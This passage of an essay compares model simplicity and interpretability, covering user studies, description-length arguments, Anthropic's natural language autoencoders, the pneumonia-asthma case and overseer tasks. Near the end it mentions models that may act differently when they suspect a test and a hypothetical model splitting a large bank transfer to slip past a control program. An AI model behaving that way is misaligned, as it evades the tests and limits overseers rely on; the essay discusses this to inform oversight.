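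| Posts ranked by | How the algorithm works | Condition it fails | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of likes | count | none | at least 79.6% |
| Writing quality | ratings by GPT-4o, a language model | none | at least 79.6% |
| Severe toxicity | neural network | none | at least 79.6% |
| First-person pronouns | count | available | at most 61.6% |
| Commas as a share of punctuation | count and division | available | at most 61.6% |
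| Likes minus 20 × retweets, divided by views | arithmetic | compact | at most 61.6% |
| Likes, with some posts swapped at random | count plus noise | aligned | at most 61.6% |

The comma ranking is vastly simpler than the writing-quality ranking by parameter count or number of steps, yet people predicted the writing-quality ranking far better. So in this task, computational simplicity was neither necessary nor sufficient for functional interpretability.

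Participants also described what they thought their algorithm did. Only 133 of the 1,250 were completely or mostly right, and 125 of those had an algorithm that met all three conditions. The rest usually relied on whatever explanation came to mind. Among people whose algorithm did not use likes, views or other signs of engagement, 44 percent thought it did. Some participants kept adding factors when their practice answers were wrong, and ended up with theories too vague to disprove.

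### How far the theory can be trusted

Popowski and colleagues decided for themselves which algorithms met which conditions, and some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they judged that ranking posts by how caring they are fails the alignment condition because the underlying classifier makes too many mistakes on political posts. They also admit that compactness has no clear boundary. If a result contradicted the theory, someone could protect the theory by reclassifying the algorithm.

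An earlier version of the study shows the danger. It included a ranking by likes divided by views, which the researchers had classed as not compact, but people predicted it significantly better than chance. The researchers found that many participants had used other patterns that happened to give the same answers. When a follow-up used posts without those patterns, accuracy fell. They then dropped this ranking from the main study, partly because a formula with only two variables was a borderline case. They reported all of this and registered their hypothesis in advance. The wide gap between the two groups would also be surprising if the classifications were arbitrary. Still, independent raters would have made the test stronger.

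One of the three conditions is also nearly true by definition, because if a person and an algorithm apply a concept differently, the person's predictions will be wrong wherever they differ. The theory's claims about the other two conditions are more informative.

The secrecy of the rules matters more. Once someone says "the post with the higher share of commas goes first", anyone can apply the comma rule. The study's data support this, since people who had worked out their algorithm exactly were right 97.5 percent of the time. Popowski and colleagues observe that people mainly struggled to find the rule and rarely to apply it. Availability therefore seems necessary for discovering a rule from examples, but not for understanding one that has been disclosed. This makes the result relevant to social media users, since platforms rarely tell them how their feeds work, but much less relevant to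 an auditor who can read the code.

Telling people how an algorithm works would help more for some algorithms than for others. A person who knew the formula based on likes, retweets and views would still need to do some arithmetic for each post, and knowing that an algorithm swaps posts at random doesn't reveal which ones. The writing-quality algorithm has no short rule to disclose beyond the instructions given to GPT-4o. People could predict GPT-4o's rankings because they already had a similar concept of good writing.

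Even that success may be partly luck. On the pairs in the study, ranking posts by writing quality, as the algorithm did, gave the same answer as ranking them by lack of toxicity 85 percent of the time. Someone who thought the algorithm was hiding abuse could have scored well, and fewer people identified it exactly than identified any of the other four algorithms that met all the conditions. One participant got 87 percent on the formula with likes, retweets and views by always choosing the shorter post. People who rely on such patterns can predict the output as long as the patterns hold, but they would fail on a polite, badly written post or a long post that the formula ranks highly.

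Participants also needed only a rough idea of the algorithm to answer the questions, because each pair combined a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth. Two posts of middling quality would have been much harder to tell apart, and the result might not hold for people who need to know exactly where a model's cutoff is.

Finally, people can predict GPT-4o's ratings without knowing how GPT-4o produces them. Popowski and colleagues accept this, and say that people often need to understand an algorithm's internals to detect its errors. Their experiment tested only functional interpretability, and the language model was not mechanistically interpretable to participants.

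### Which measures track size

Size matters most when people have to do a model's calculations themselves. They take longer when there are more steps, and they make more mistakes when the path through a decision tree is longer. They also guess the output of a visible linear model much more accurately when it has two inputs than when it has eight. These tasks all test simulatability, which limits a model's size by definition, so the experiments mainly show how low that limit is. Eight weights are too many for people to use without pen and paper, and about 100 operations are too many even with a worksheet.

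The other measures don't vary reliably with model size. People given a smaller model didn't rely more on its good advice or correct its bad advice better, and they sometimes found longer rules more convincing. People's ability to predict a model's behaviour without calculating it seems to depend on whether they already have a concept that matches what the model does. None of these experiments tested mechanistic interpretability, so they can't show whether people would find it easier to learn how a smaller network works.

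These experiments also don't show that understanding is independent of every kind of simplicity. Popowski and colleagues call an algorithm compact if a person can think of it as one idea, and they suggest measuring this by description length. "Well-written posts first" is a very short description for someone who knows what good writing is, even though the model that ranks the posts is enormous.

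## The argument that understanding requires a short description

People could predict how GPT-4o would rank posts because "well-written posts first" is a short description that they already understood. This suggests an argument that simplicity and interpretability are linked after all:

1. People have limited memory and time.
2. To understand something is to hold a description of it that yields its behaviour.
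3. Therefore people can understand only things that have short descriptions.

This argument is better than the usual belief about small models because it doesn't depend on parameter count or model type. It also applies to both functional and mechanistic interpretability, since we can describe either a model's outputs or how its parts produce them.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the argument against attempts to explain large models in detail. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, but an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory would be under a kilobyte, about a paragraph. If such an explanation existed, engineers could presumably have made the model far smaller. The article quotes the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, the problem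 would have been solved long ago.

The second premise has support from Daniel Wilkenfeld's philosophical account of understanding as compression, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws on. For example, one equation and the starting conditions can reproduce thousands of recorded positions of a pendulum and predict positions that nobody recorded. If the observations were purely random, nothing shorter than the full list would reproduce them, and there would be nothing to understand.

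### A proof that simpler explanations make mistakes

Rao (2025) states the argument as theorems in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Rao defines an explanation as a function that approximates the model and is simple enough for people, and measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Suppose the shortest program for a model's function takes 10,000 bits and an explanation takes 5,000. If the explanation matched the model on every input, it would be a 5,000-bit program for the model's function, which is impossible. So any explanation shorter than the model's shortest program must differ from the model on at least one input.

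The proof doesn't show how often a short description must be wrong, which could be on one input in a trillion. But for most functions, it must be wrong very often. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ yes/no functions of ten bits but fewer than 2¹⁰¹ descriptions of 100 bits or less, so almost no function has an exact description that short. Even if a description only has to be right on three quarters of the inputs, fewer than one function in 2⁹² has one of 100 bits or less. Rao likewise concludes that random functions can't have explanations that are both simple and accurate.

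Trained networks tend to compute functions with short descriptions, not random functions. But a large language model stores many facts that don't follow from one another. If it stores a million such facts and each takes 20 bits, a complete description of its behaviour is at least 2.5 megabytes long in any language that doesn't already contain those facts. This seems the best reason to doubt that anyone could understand such a model completely.

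Rao's theorem, however, is about the function, not the size of the model that computes it. A network with a billion parameters might compute parity, which has a short description. Rao also defines interpretable functions as those below some limit on Kolmogorov complexity, so the theorem assumes the link between understanding and short descriptions and can't be evidence for it.

### Scoring explanations in bits

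Statisticians have a related principle for choosing between models, called minimum description length. The best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest total description:

L(data) = L(model) + L(data | model).

The first term on the right is the number of bits needed to state the model, and the second is the number needed to recover the data once the model is known. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply this to explanations. The network's behaviour takes the place of the data, and the explanation takes the place of the model. The second term then measures unfaithfulness, as the number of bits needed to correct the explanation. (ARC's surprise accounting similarly adds the cost of an explanation to whatever it leaves unexplained.)

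Suppose a network computes ten-bit parity correctly on all but three of the 1,024 inputs, and that stating the parity rule takes 20 bits. Naming each exception takes another 10 bits, so the rule and its exceptions take 50 bits, compared with 1,024 for a list of all the outputs. The rule alone is shorter still, but it is wrong on three inputs. Gauderis and colleagues limit such errors by first setting a minimum level of faithfulness and then looking for the shortest explanation that meets it.

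They also require explanations to be compositional, meaning that a reader can describe each part separately and combine the descriptions into an account of the whole. Each description must be detailed enough to reconstruct what its part does. "A mathematical function" is not detailed enough, because it would be true of any part.

The length of such an explanation has two components. *Representation complexity* is the number of bits needed to describe the parts and their connections. *Interpretation complexity* is the number needed to relate those parts to concepts the reader has. Gauderis and colleagues calculate the first for a small classifier that uses 64 inputs to identify one of two animals and one of two colours. They allow 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each part or connection:

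| Arrangement | Parts and connections | Parameters | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table of weights | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour share an intermediate step | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Colour no longer uses that step | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last change removes a connection and eight weights that the colour decision didn't need, which saves 80 bits. It also makes the classifier clearer, because a reader can now study animals and colours separately.

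Saving bits doesn't always help the reader. If the new parts had been so strange that relating them to familiar concepts took 100 extra bits, the explanation would have become longer overall. Under what Gauderis and colleagues call the parsimony criterion, a change is worthwhile only if it saves at least as much representation complexity as it adds in interpretation complexity. But nobody can measure interpretation complexity without asking people. The proposed solution is to choose a code that gives shorter lengths to the kinds of structure people are expected to find clear, such as sparse ones. If the code ranks models in the same order as people would, compression is guaranteed to help, but it is hard to establish whether any code does so. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the right measure of an explanation's simplicity as an open question.

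Explanatory optimism is the hope that compression will expose ideas people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who coined the term, give a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligent system within some class, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. The alternative is that models rely on "alien concepts", which nobody could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for either version or define the class of systems. They consider the weak version necessary for mechanistic interpretability to succeed, which is a reason to hope it is true but doesn't count as evidence for it.

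The formal results of Gauderis and colleagues don't assume explanatory optimism. If a model has no clearer description, a code that tracks clarity won't compress it. But without that optimism, there is little reason to expect that shortening a model's description in bits will make it easier to understand.

### Short for whom, and of what?

A short description isn't enough for understanding. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a zip file is shorter than the original document but usually no easier to understand. Models can also be small and hard to understand. Researchers still can't explain most of ARC's 432-weight network, even though its weights take up about 1.7 kilobytes at 32 bits each, not far above the limit that AI Frontiers sets for a whole explanation.

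Whether understanding requires a short description depends on the language of the description. "It reports whether there is a pedestrian" is a short and fairly accurate description of Hinton's example for anyone who knows what a pedestrian looks like. It gives only functional interpretability, and people can't use it to predict which unusual images will fool the network. Engineers can't replace the network with that sentence, because a computer would need the concept of a pedestrian spelled out. A model can therefore have a short explanation for people without being larger than it needs to be.

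Rao dismisses the choice of language because it shifts Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. But if a language has all of a person's concepts built in, that constant may have to cover everything the person knows, which could be far more than a kilobyte. So we can conclude very little from the theorem about whether an explanation will be short for a human reader.

The reader's vocabulary can also make a model harder to understand. A concept that the model uses constantly might take pages to express in English, or might be alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. But they think people could learn some unfamiliar machine concepts with effort and good explanations.

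The first premise is true of what people can hold in mind at once, but people also take notes, use tools and study subjects for years, as doctors do to learn medicine. The strong principle of explanatory optimism allows for enough time, memory devices and other aids. A "short" description could then fill a shelf of textbooks, which is a much weaker requirement than fitting in a kilobyte. The idea of understanding as compression doesn't set the stricter limit either, because it only requires an explanation to be shorter than what it explains. A one-gigabyte explanation of a one-terabyte model would be a thousandfold compression, even though nobody could remember it.

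People can also understand part of something that has no short description as a whole. For example, a table that gives a random yes or no for each combination of ten bits takes 1,024 bits to describe, but someone who cares only about inputs that start with eight zeros needs just four. Rao proves more generally that explanations of a model's behaviour in one region can be much simpler than explanations of all its behaviour. Similarly, one can follow OpenAI's 12-node circuit for closing quotation marks without a short account of the rest of the network. The reader does need to know where such an explanation stops applying, which may be hard to describe.

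How much detail an explanation needs depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". A rough account may be enough for nudging a model's behaviour but useless as a guarantee.

A short description may also exist without anyone being able to find it. Suppose a good random number generator filled a table of a million bits from a 100-bit seed. The generator and the seed briefly describe the whole table, but a reader who sees only the table might have to try around 2¹⁰⁰ seeds to find this description. Since Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, failure to find a short explanation of ARC's network doesn't show that there isn't one. This weakens the argument that a model can't be understood, though an explanation nobody has found doesn't help anyone understand the model today.

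A short, known description may still take too long to use, as Rule 30 does for distant cells. The second premise should therefore say that the description yields the behaviour in the time available, which limits the number of steps as well as the number of bits. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that standard description length is a poor model of people because it assumes unlimited computing power. They point to a newer measure, epiplexity, which counts only the structure that an observer with limited computing power could extract.

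With these corrections, the argument is convincing about complete functional interpretability. Someone who can predict everything a model does must have a description that is manageable in their own vocabulary and quick enough to apply. In that sense, simplicity and interpretability are not logically independent. But it is the explanation that must be simple, and its length can differ greatly from the model's size. A chain of XORs for a million bits has a one-line explanation, while ARC's far smaller network has no known explanation of manageable length.

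### What short explanations leave out

The easiest way to shorten a description is to leave things out. AI Frontiers warns that compressing a model to its main features loses the rare cases, where the risks often are. In the parity example, the 20-bit rule is right more than 99.7 percent of the time, but an auditor may care most about the three exceptions.

Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested how misleading a simplified model can be. They trained small transformers to match brackets and to complete computer code, then simplified them, for example by keeping only the few directions in which a model's internal activity varied most. Researchers often do this to plot a network's activity and look for patterns. On familiar kinds of data, a version with only four dimensions matched the original's predictions almost perfectly.

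The simplified versions were less faithful to the original models on new kinds of data, such as brackets in unfamiliar structures, deeper nesting and other programming languages. Sometimes the original model handled the new cases and the simplified one failed, and sometimes the simplified one did better. Either mismatch is a problem for someone using the simplified version to predict the original. Requiring a minimum level of faithfulness wouldn't have caught these mismatches if the researchers had measured it only on familiar data. The models were small, so the size of the effect in large ones is uncertain, but in a model of any size, a detail that makes no difference on familiar data looks safe to discard.

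Choosing explanations because they are simple has other costs. Sinha, Mickus and colleagues, in *Simplicity is not as simple as you think*, a 2025 workshop paper, studied post-hoc explanations that give each word in a text a weight for its influence on a classifier. They measured simplicity by entropy:

S = −Σ wᵢ log₂ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the share of the total weight on word i. For "I had a bad day", S is 0 if all the weight is on "bad" and about 2.3 if all five words have equal weight. A lower score means a simpler explanation.

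Three people compared pairs of explanations produced from 24 versions of BERT. They largely agreed about which explanation was simpler (correlations of 0.84 to 0.92). They agreed much less about which was easier to make sense of (0.23 to 0.32), and their preference for simple explanations only weakly matched their views on which made sense (0.27). Three people are too few to show what readers in general prefer. But if even they disagreed about what makes sense, a formula for simplicity can't replace asking the intended readers.

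The other results don't depend on those three people's preferences. On all four datasets tested, the best classifier's explanations were less simple than the worst one's, so picking a classifier for its simple explanations could mean picking a less accurate one. Texts that people disagreed about how to label didn't reliably get more complicated explanations, so a simple explanation can make a hard case look easy. Sinha and colleagues advise against optimising explanations for simplicity.

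A short explanation may also seem right when it isn't. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations, and treats parsimony, plausibility and fidelity to the model as separate qualities. It notes that an explanation can be technically correct without seeming plausible to people, or plausible without being correct. When an explanation looks odd, people often can't tell whether the explanation or the model is wrong.

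### Short explanations from very large tools

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool that writes short explanations of the numbers inside a language model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which uses two copies of the model. The first copy turns the list of numbers at one token into a text of under 500 tokens. The second, a shortened copy, has to reconstruct the numbers from that text alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstructions, and the second copy can recover 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the numbers from the resulting texts.

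The training doesn't reward readability. In some early runs the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved, so people couldn't use descriptions that were working better for the second copy. This is an example of the problem of the reader's vocabulary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided it by first training both copies on ordinary summaries. They then checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse. Cutting the texts to two or three sentences made the reconstructions much worse, which directly measures what a shorter explanation loses.

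The texts often contain false details. For example, when given a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a source the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true.

The tool has nevertheless been useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model had inferred the user was a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. In a separate test, AI agents using the tool could find the root cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour without seeing its training data.

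Such tools started a debate about whether it makes sense to explain one opaque model with another. Some researchers think trust in a tool should fall as its complexity rises, because a complex tool can fail in more ways and may produce false explanations that a simple one couldn't express. Others reply that trust should depend on whether anyone can test the particular claim. This reply seems right where a test exists. Friedman and colleagues' simplifications were misleading even though they used basic mathematics, while researchers could check the Russian explanation against the training data.

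But some of the most important claims can't be tested directly. Anthropic's tool also produces texts suggesting that a model suspects it is being evaluated, even when the model's own output doesn't mention this, and nobody can observe the suspicion itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic, and signs of suspicion fell or stayed the same in every one. This is good evidence that the tool tracks something relevant, but it doesn't confirm any single explanation. An explanation's brevity also doesn't help a reader understand how the tool arrived at it.

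## What simplicity and interpretability each give an overseer

An overseer usually has a narrow task, such as checking that a lender's model never penalises people for having a job, or telling a patient why a hospital's software rated them as high-risk. The overseer rarely has to understand the whole model. Some of these tasks call for a small model, some for a model that somebody understands, and some for neither.

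### Checks that don't require understanding

Anyone can test the loan rule on all eight possible applicants. Whether an overseer can test every input depends on how many possible inputs there are, not on the size of the model. A network with a billion parameters and 20 yes/no features has only about a million possible inputs, which a computer can work through. A linear model with 100 yes/no features has only 101 parameters but far too many possible inputs to test. The overseer also needs to know the right answer for each input, which has to come from a source other than the model.

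A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. Suppose a regulator wants to verify that having a job never counts against an applicant. In a linear model, a positive weight on "job" proves it, even if the model has 10,000 other inputs. Proving the same property may be infeasible for a neural network, because the type of model matters more than its size here, as in the hardness results. The regulator has to understand the property, but a computer can check the proof without anyone understanding the model.

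To reproduce a decision, an overseer needs an exact copy of the software, the same inputs and any random numbers the software used. This works even if the model is huge and opaque. The model needs to have few steps only if the overseer wants to redo the calculation by hand.

Having few inputs also makes data-entry mistakes less likely. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions and that relies on more than 130 factors. If people mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3 percent of forms with three entries. Two identical defendants could then get different scores. COMPAS is secret, but Rudin suspects from its documentation that people could interpret it if the company published it.

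### A dangerous rule about asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a system that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, a pattern Lipton later described. Patients with asthma had usually gone straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that used this rule to send them home would have denied them that care.

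The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong. Pregnant women, say, might also have received extra care and so seemed to be at low risk. The project chose logistic regression instead. This simpler model had learned the asthma pattern too, but its advantage was that the researchers could see the mistake and correct it by changing one weight.

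In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients. They trained a generalized additive model with a separate graph for each of 46 inputs and 10 terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as heat maps. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who died than for a random survivor. Their model scored 0.8576, compared with 0.8460 for a random forest and 0.8432 for logistic regression. They didn't report a score for a neural network, but the networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the readable model may have been slightly less accurate than those networks.

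The new model also gave a lower risk to people with asthma, and to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, AAAS's summary of a later talk, the earlier project missed the other two patterns because its rule-based system had no rules about chest pain or heart disease, although the neural network had probably learned those patterns too. A readable model can therefore leave out a problem that a more detailed one may reveal.

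The graph for heart rate exposed a fault in the data. About 91 percent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, and none had a rate between 40 and 120. Apparently hospital staff or researchers had entered every normal rate as zero.

A doctor can repair the asthma fault by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Training sets the average contribution of every term to zero, so deleting one doesn't bias the predictions up or down overall. The repair may be incomplete, though. Many people with asthma also wheeze, for example, and if the wheezing term has picked up part of the same pattern, it will still lower their predicted risk. Retraining without the asthma input could make this worse, because the terms for related inputs would change.

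The model has 56 terms, far too many to hold in mind, since even eight visible weights were too many for people in the apartment experiments. It was still readable because a doctor can study one graph at a time and knows what each input means. In Lipton's terms, decomposability made the model readable without simulatability.

Readers also had to bring their own knowledge, because the graphs show only associations. Nothing in the asthma graph reveals that asthma is dangerous. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), a set of slides, treats the unrepaired model as correct for health insurers, who want to know what happens to patients under the usual care. The model needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatments. Whether a model has a wrong reason can thus depend on what people use it for.

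Caruana and colleagues also trained a much larger model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,400 terms, so they didn't try to present all of it. Instead, they sorted the terms for each patient by how much each one raised the risk. One patient had a predicted risk of 93 percent, largely because of 19 hospital stays in the past year, 10 of them in the past six months. Usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. Seeing those terms may be enough to explain a prediction, but an overseer who has to check the whole model must still go through thousands of terms, and could easily miss a dangerous rule that affects only a few patients.

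### Contesting decisions and foreseeing failures

To contest a decision, a person needs to know which facts affected it and whether those facts are correct. They don't need to understand the whole model, but the reasons they receive have to accurately reflect how the model made the decision. They also need to know what the model ignores. Rudin points out that COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current charge is, and suspects that many judges don't know this, which would keep them from adjusting for it.

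Knowing a model's mechanism can help someone foresee its failures, as it did with OpenAI's bracket-counting circuit. Simplicity sometimes helps by preventing a model from learning patterns that hold only where it was trained. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a special case. Suppose two models share the same linear part, which is correct everywhere, and one of them adds a curve that it learned at one hospital. At a second hospital, the true curve has the same shape but is only c times as high. The flexible model's extra error there is proportional to (1 − c)², and the linear model's to c². The linear model therefore does better when c is below one half, and the flexible model does better when c is above it. If c is 0.3, for example, these values are 0.49 for the flexible model and 0.09 for the linear one.

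Lin and colleagues stress that a linear model has no such advantage when the pattern that changes is linear. A single weight can express the asthma rule, for example, and logistic regression learned it. An overseer therefore can't assume that a simple model will be safe in a new hospital.

| Task | Does it need a small model? | Does it need an understood model? | What else matters |
|---|---|---|---|
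| Testing all inputs | No | No | Few possible inputs, and known right answers |
| Proving a property | No, but it helps within one type of model | No | A type of model that makes the proof feasible |
| Reproducing a decision | Only if done by hand | No | The same software and inputs |
| Spotting a wrong reason | No, but size makes a full check slower | Yes | Knowledge of the subject |
| Contesting a decision | No, but few factors should affect each decision | Yes, for that decision | Faithful reasons and correct facts |
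| Foreseeing failure on new inputs | No, but it sometimes helps | Not always, but it often helps | Knowing how the new inputs will differ |
| Repairing a fault | No | Not for a known fault, but it helps to find others | Parts that one can change separately |

No task in the table always needs both properties. But a defendant who wants to recalculate a score by hand and then dispute it would need a short calculation and inputs with clear meanings.

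### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that organisations should stop using black boxes with post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. A post-hoc explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because then people could use it instead of the model. An explanation that matches the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in the remaining cases, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

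An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well but give the wrong reasons for them. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If so, a defendant told that COMPAS rated him high-risk because he is black would be given the wrong reason.

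Rudin's other main premise is that readable models are often just as accurate, at least on tabular data with meaningful inputs. The CORELS method produced a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

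Readability can also improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The methods differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly.

The three CORELS rules are both simple and interpretable, so we can't tell from them which property an overseer should want. But Rudin also considers some models with many parts interpretable, and for images recommends neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples, such as a bird's head with the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. The networks use these comparisons to calculate their answers, and they were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from.

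The case against post-hoc explanations seems overstated for some uses. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand what a black box does and make more accurate decisions with it. An explanation that is right nine times in ten might well help a doctor who can check it against other evidence. It is much less useful to a defendant, who has one decision to contest and no way to know whether the explanation for it is wrong.

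### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer a reason why readable models do so well. Many different models often fit a finite dataset about equally well. The *Rashomon set*, which takes its name from a film about conflicting accounts of the same crimes, contains every model f in some class whose error is close to the lowest possible:

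error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ,

where θ is a margin that the researcher chooses. The larger this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model.

Suppose 1 percent of the 100,000 models in a class are accurate. A random selection of 526 models then has a more than 99 percent chance of including an accurate one. If only 0.1 percent are accurate, the selection needs 5,156 models for the same chance. The selection represents a simpler class inside the larger one, such as short scoring systems with whole-number weights inside the class of all linear models.

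This version of the argument has an important gap because the simple models people want aren't a random selection, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge. "Simpler" here also means only that the class has fewer members, so a class of 526 random neural networks would count as simple even if each network were as opaque as the networks left out.

They therefore prove a second result, which assumes that every accurate complex model has a simple model close to it and that small changes to a model cause only small changes in its error. If the set of accurate models is also large enough, some of these simple models must be accurate too. Ten-bit parity violates the first assumption, since no decision tree limited to nine checks comes close to it.

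It's usually hard to check these conditions or measure the Rashomon set directly. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods first, because similar results from very different methods are a sign that the set is large. *Interpretable Machine Learning (2021)* presents this as a rule of thumb based on a correlation, so similar results can give an overseer good reason to search for a readable model but can't guarantee that the search will succeed. The search can also be much harder than running the standard methods.

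Semenova and colleagues also tested 52 public datasets with increasingly deep decision trees or increasingly complex polynomials. In every case, the lowest achievable training error fell at first but soon levelled off, while the share of models that came close to it shrank. This is good evidence about modest models on datasets like these, but little evidence about whether a readable model could match a large network on images or text.

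The Rashomon set also matters when people contest decisions. Two equally accurate models can disagree about individuals, so a lender's model might reject an applicant whom the other would approve. The lender can't justify that rejection by citing its model's accuracy.

### Is demonstrated reliability enough?

Some philosophers of medicine think overseers should care more about whether a model works than about why it works. One of them, Alex John London, notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that it's still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. On this view, good trials are better evidence than plausible explanations, which are often misleading when medical knowledge is incomplete. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless something makes up for the patients harmed by their lower accuracy.

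Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that accuracy doesn't guarantee better health. Doctors may ignore a model they don't understand, or respond badly to its outputs, so patients might do better with a less accurate model that doctors can interpret. Preferring black boxes could therefore be lethal too. This seems possible, but only studies of patients can show how often it happens. London also wants trials that measure patients' health, so the two sides largely agree on what evidence would settle the matter.

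Grote (2023) raises a stronger objection in *The Allure of Simplicity*, which is that a model's accuracy may not carry over even to another hospital in the same city, whereas a drug's effects usually carry over to other hospitals if the trial includes the right kinds of patient. One model for detecting eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but couldn't grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Other models diagnosed Covid-19 accurately from chest X-rays by relying on text markers or the position of patients' shoulders. A trial at the original hospital might not reveal such a shortcut, but someone who knew the model relied on it would expect the model to fail elsewhere.

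Grote favours building interpretability into models, but doesn't conclude that doctors should use simple ones. Grote distinguishes a strong version of this approach, which uses simple models such as regressions and small trees, from a moderate one, which adds readable components to deep networks. The strong version may not be feasible where deep networks do very well, as with medical images. An example of the moderate version is a network that judges breast lesions by comparing them with typical cases. Its AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Nobody knew how an unrestricted network would have compared, so it's unclear how much the readable design reduced accuracy.

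Grote also holds that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new settings. More varied training data can make an opaque model more robust. And a doctor who understands every graph in the pneumonia model can't tell from it how another hospital treats asthma. Grote's position seems the most reasonable, because trials and understanding reveal different faults.

### When neither property is available

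The most capable AI systems, often called frontier models, are large, and nobody fully understands one or has a readable model that does the same work. A safety argument for a frontier model, meaning a reasoned case that using it won't cause serious harm, therefore has to rest on something other than small size or full understanding.

One basis is testing. If n randomly chosen tests produce no failures, an overseer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After a million tests without a failure, a model could still fail nearly 3,000 times in a billion uses. The bound holds only if the tests resemble real use, but a frontier model has no fixed range of uses, and some users will deliberately try to make it misbehave. The model may also behave differently when it detects a test, and Anthropic's text explanations suggested that models sometimes suspect they are being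 tested without mentioning it.

An overseer can also limit what the model can do. Suppose a model can request bank transfers, but a separate program blocks any transfer above $1,000 unless a person approves it. That program can be both simple and interpretable, and an engineer may be able to prove that it works whatever the model requests. But this protects only against harms that people can anticipate and define. A model might split one large transfer into many small ones, and no short program can reliably block bad medical advice.

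Partial explanations can provide further evidence, as they did when Anthropic's researchers traced the unexpected Russian answers to their cause. Such methods can reveal a fault, but they can't yet show there are no others, because most of each model remains unexplained. For now, the case for a frontier model's safety depends mainly on tests and outside limits, and interpretability can strengthen parts of it.

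### What to ask for

An overseer who hears that a model is simple should ask in what way it is simple. Knowing the parameter count usually helps less than knowing how many inputs are possible, how many facts affect one decision, how many steps the calculation takes, and how much code prepares the inputs.

The overseer should also ask whether anyone has tried a readable model on the same task. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin proposes forbidding a black box whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. Rudin's weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are. The weaker proposal seems easier to enforce, because a regulator can check a reported result but would struggle to establish that no equally accurate readable model exists.

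If developers claim that a model is interpretable, the overseer should ask who understands it and what they can do with that understanding. Developers could demonstrate their understanding by predicting the model's outputs on cases the overseer chooses, including unfamiliar kinds, or by predicting how changing one part will affect the rest. If they offer post-hoc explanations, they should report how often these are faithful, and on which data. If the purpose is to let people contest decisions, the test should involve people like those affected, since a graph that is obvious to its designer may mean nothing to a patient or a defendant.

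## How laws and official guidance use the two notions

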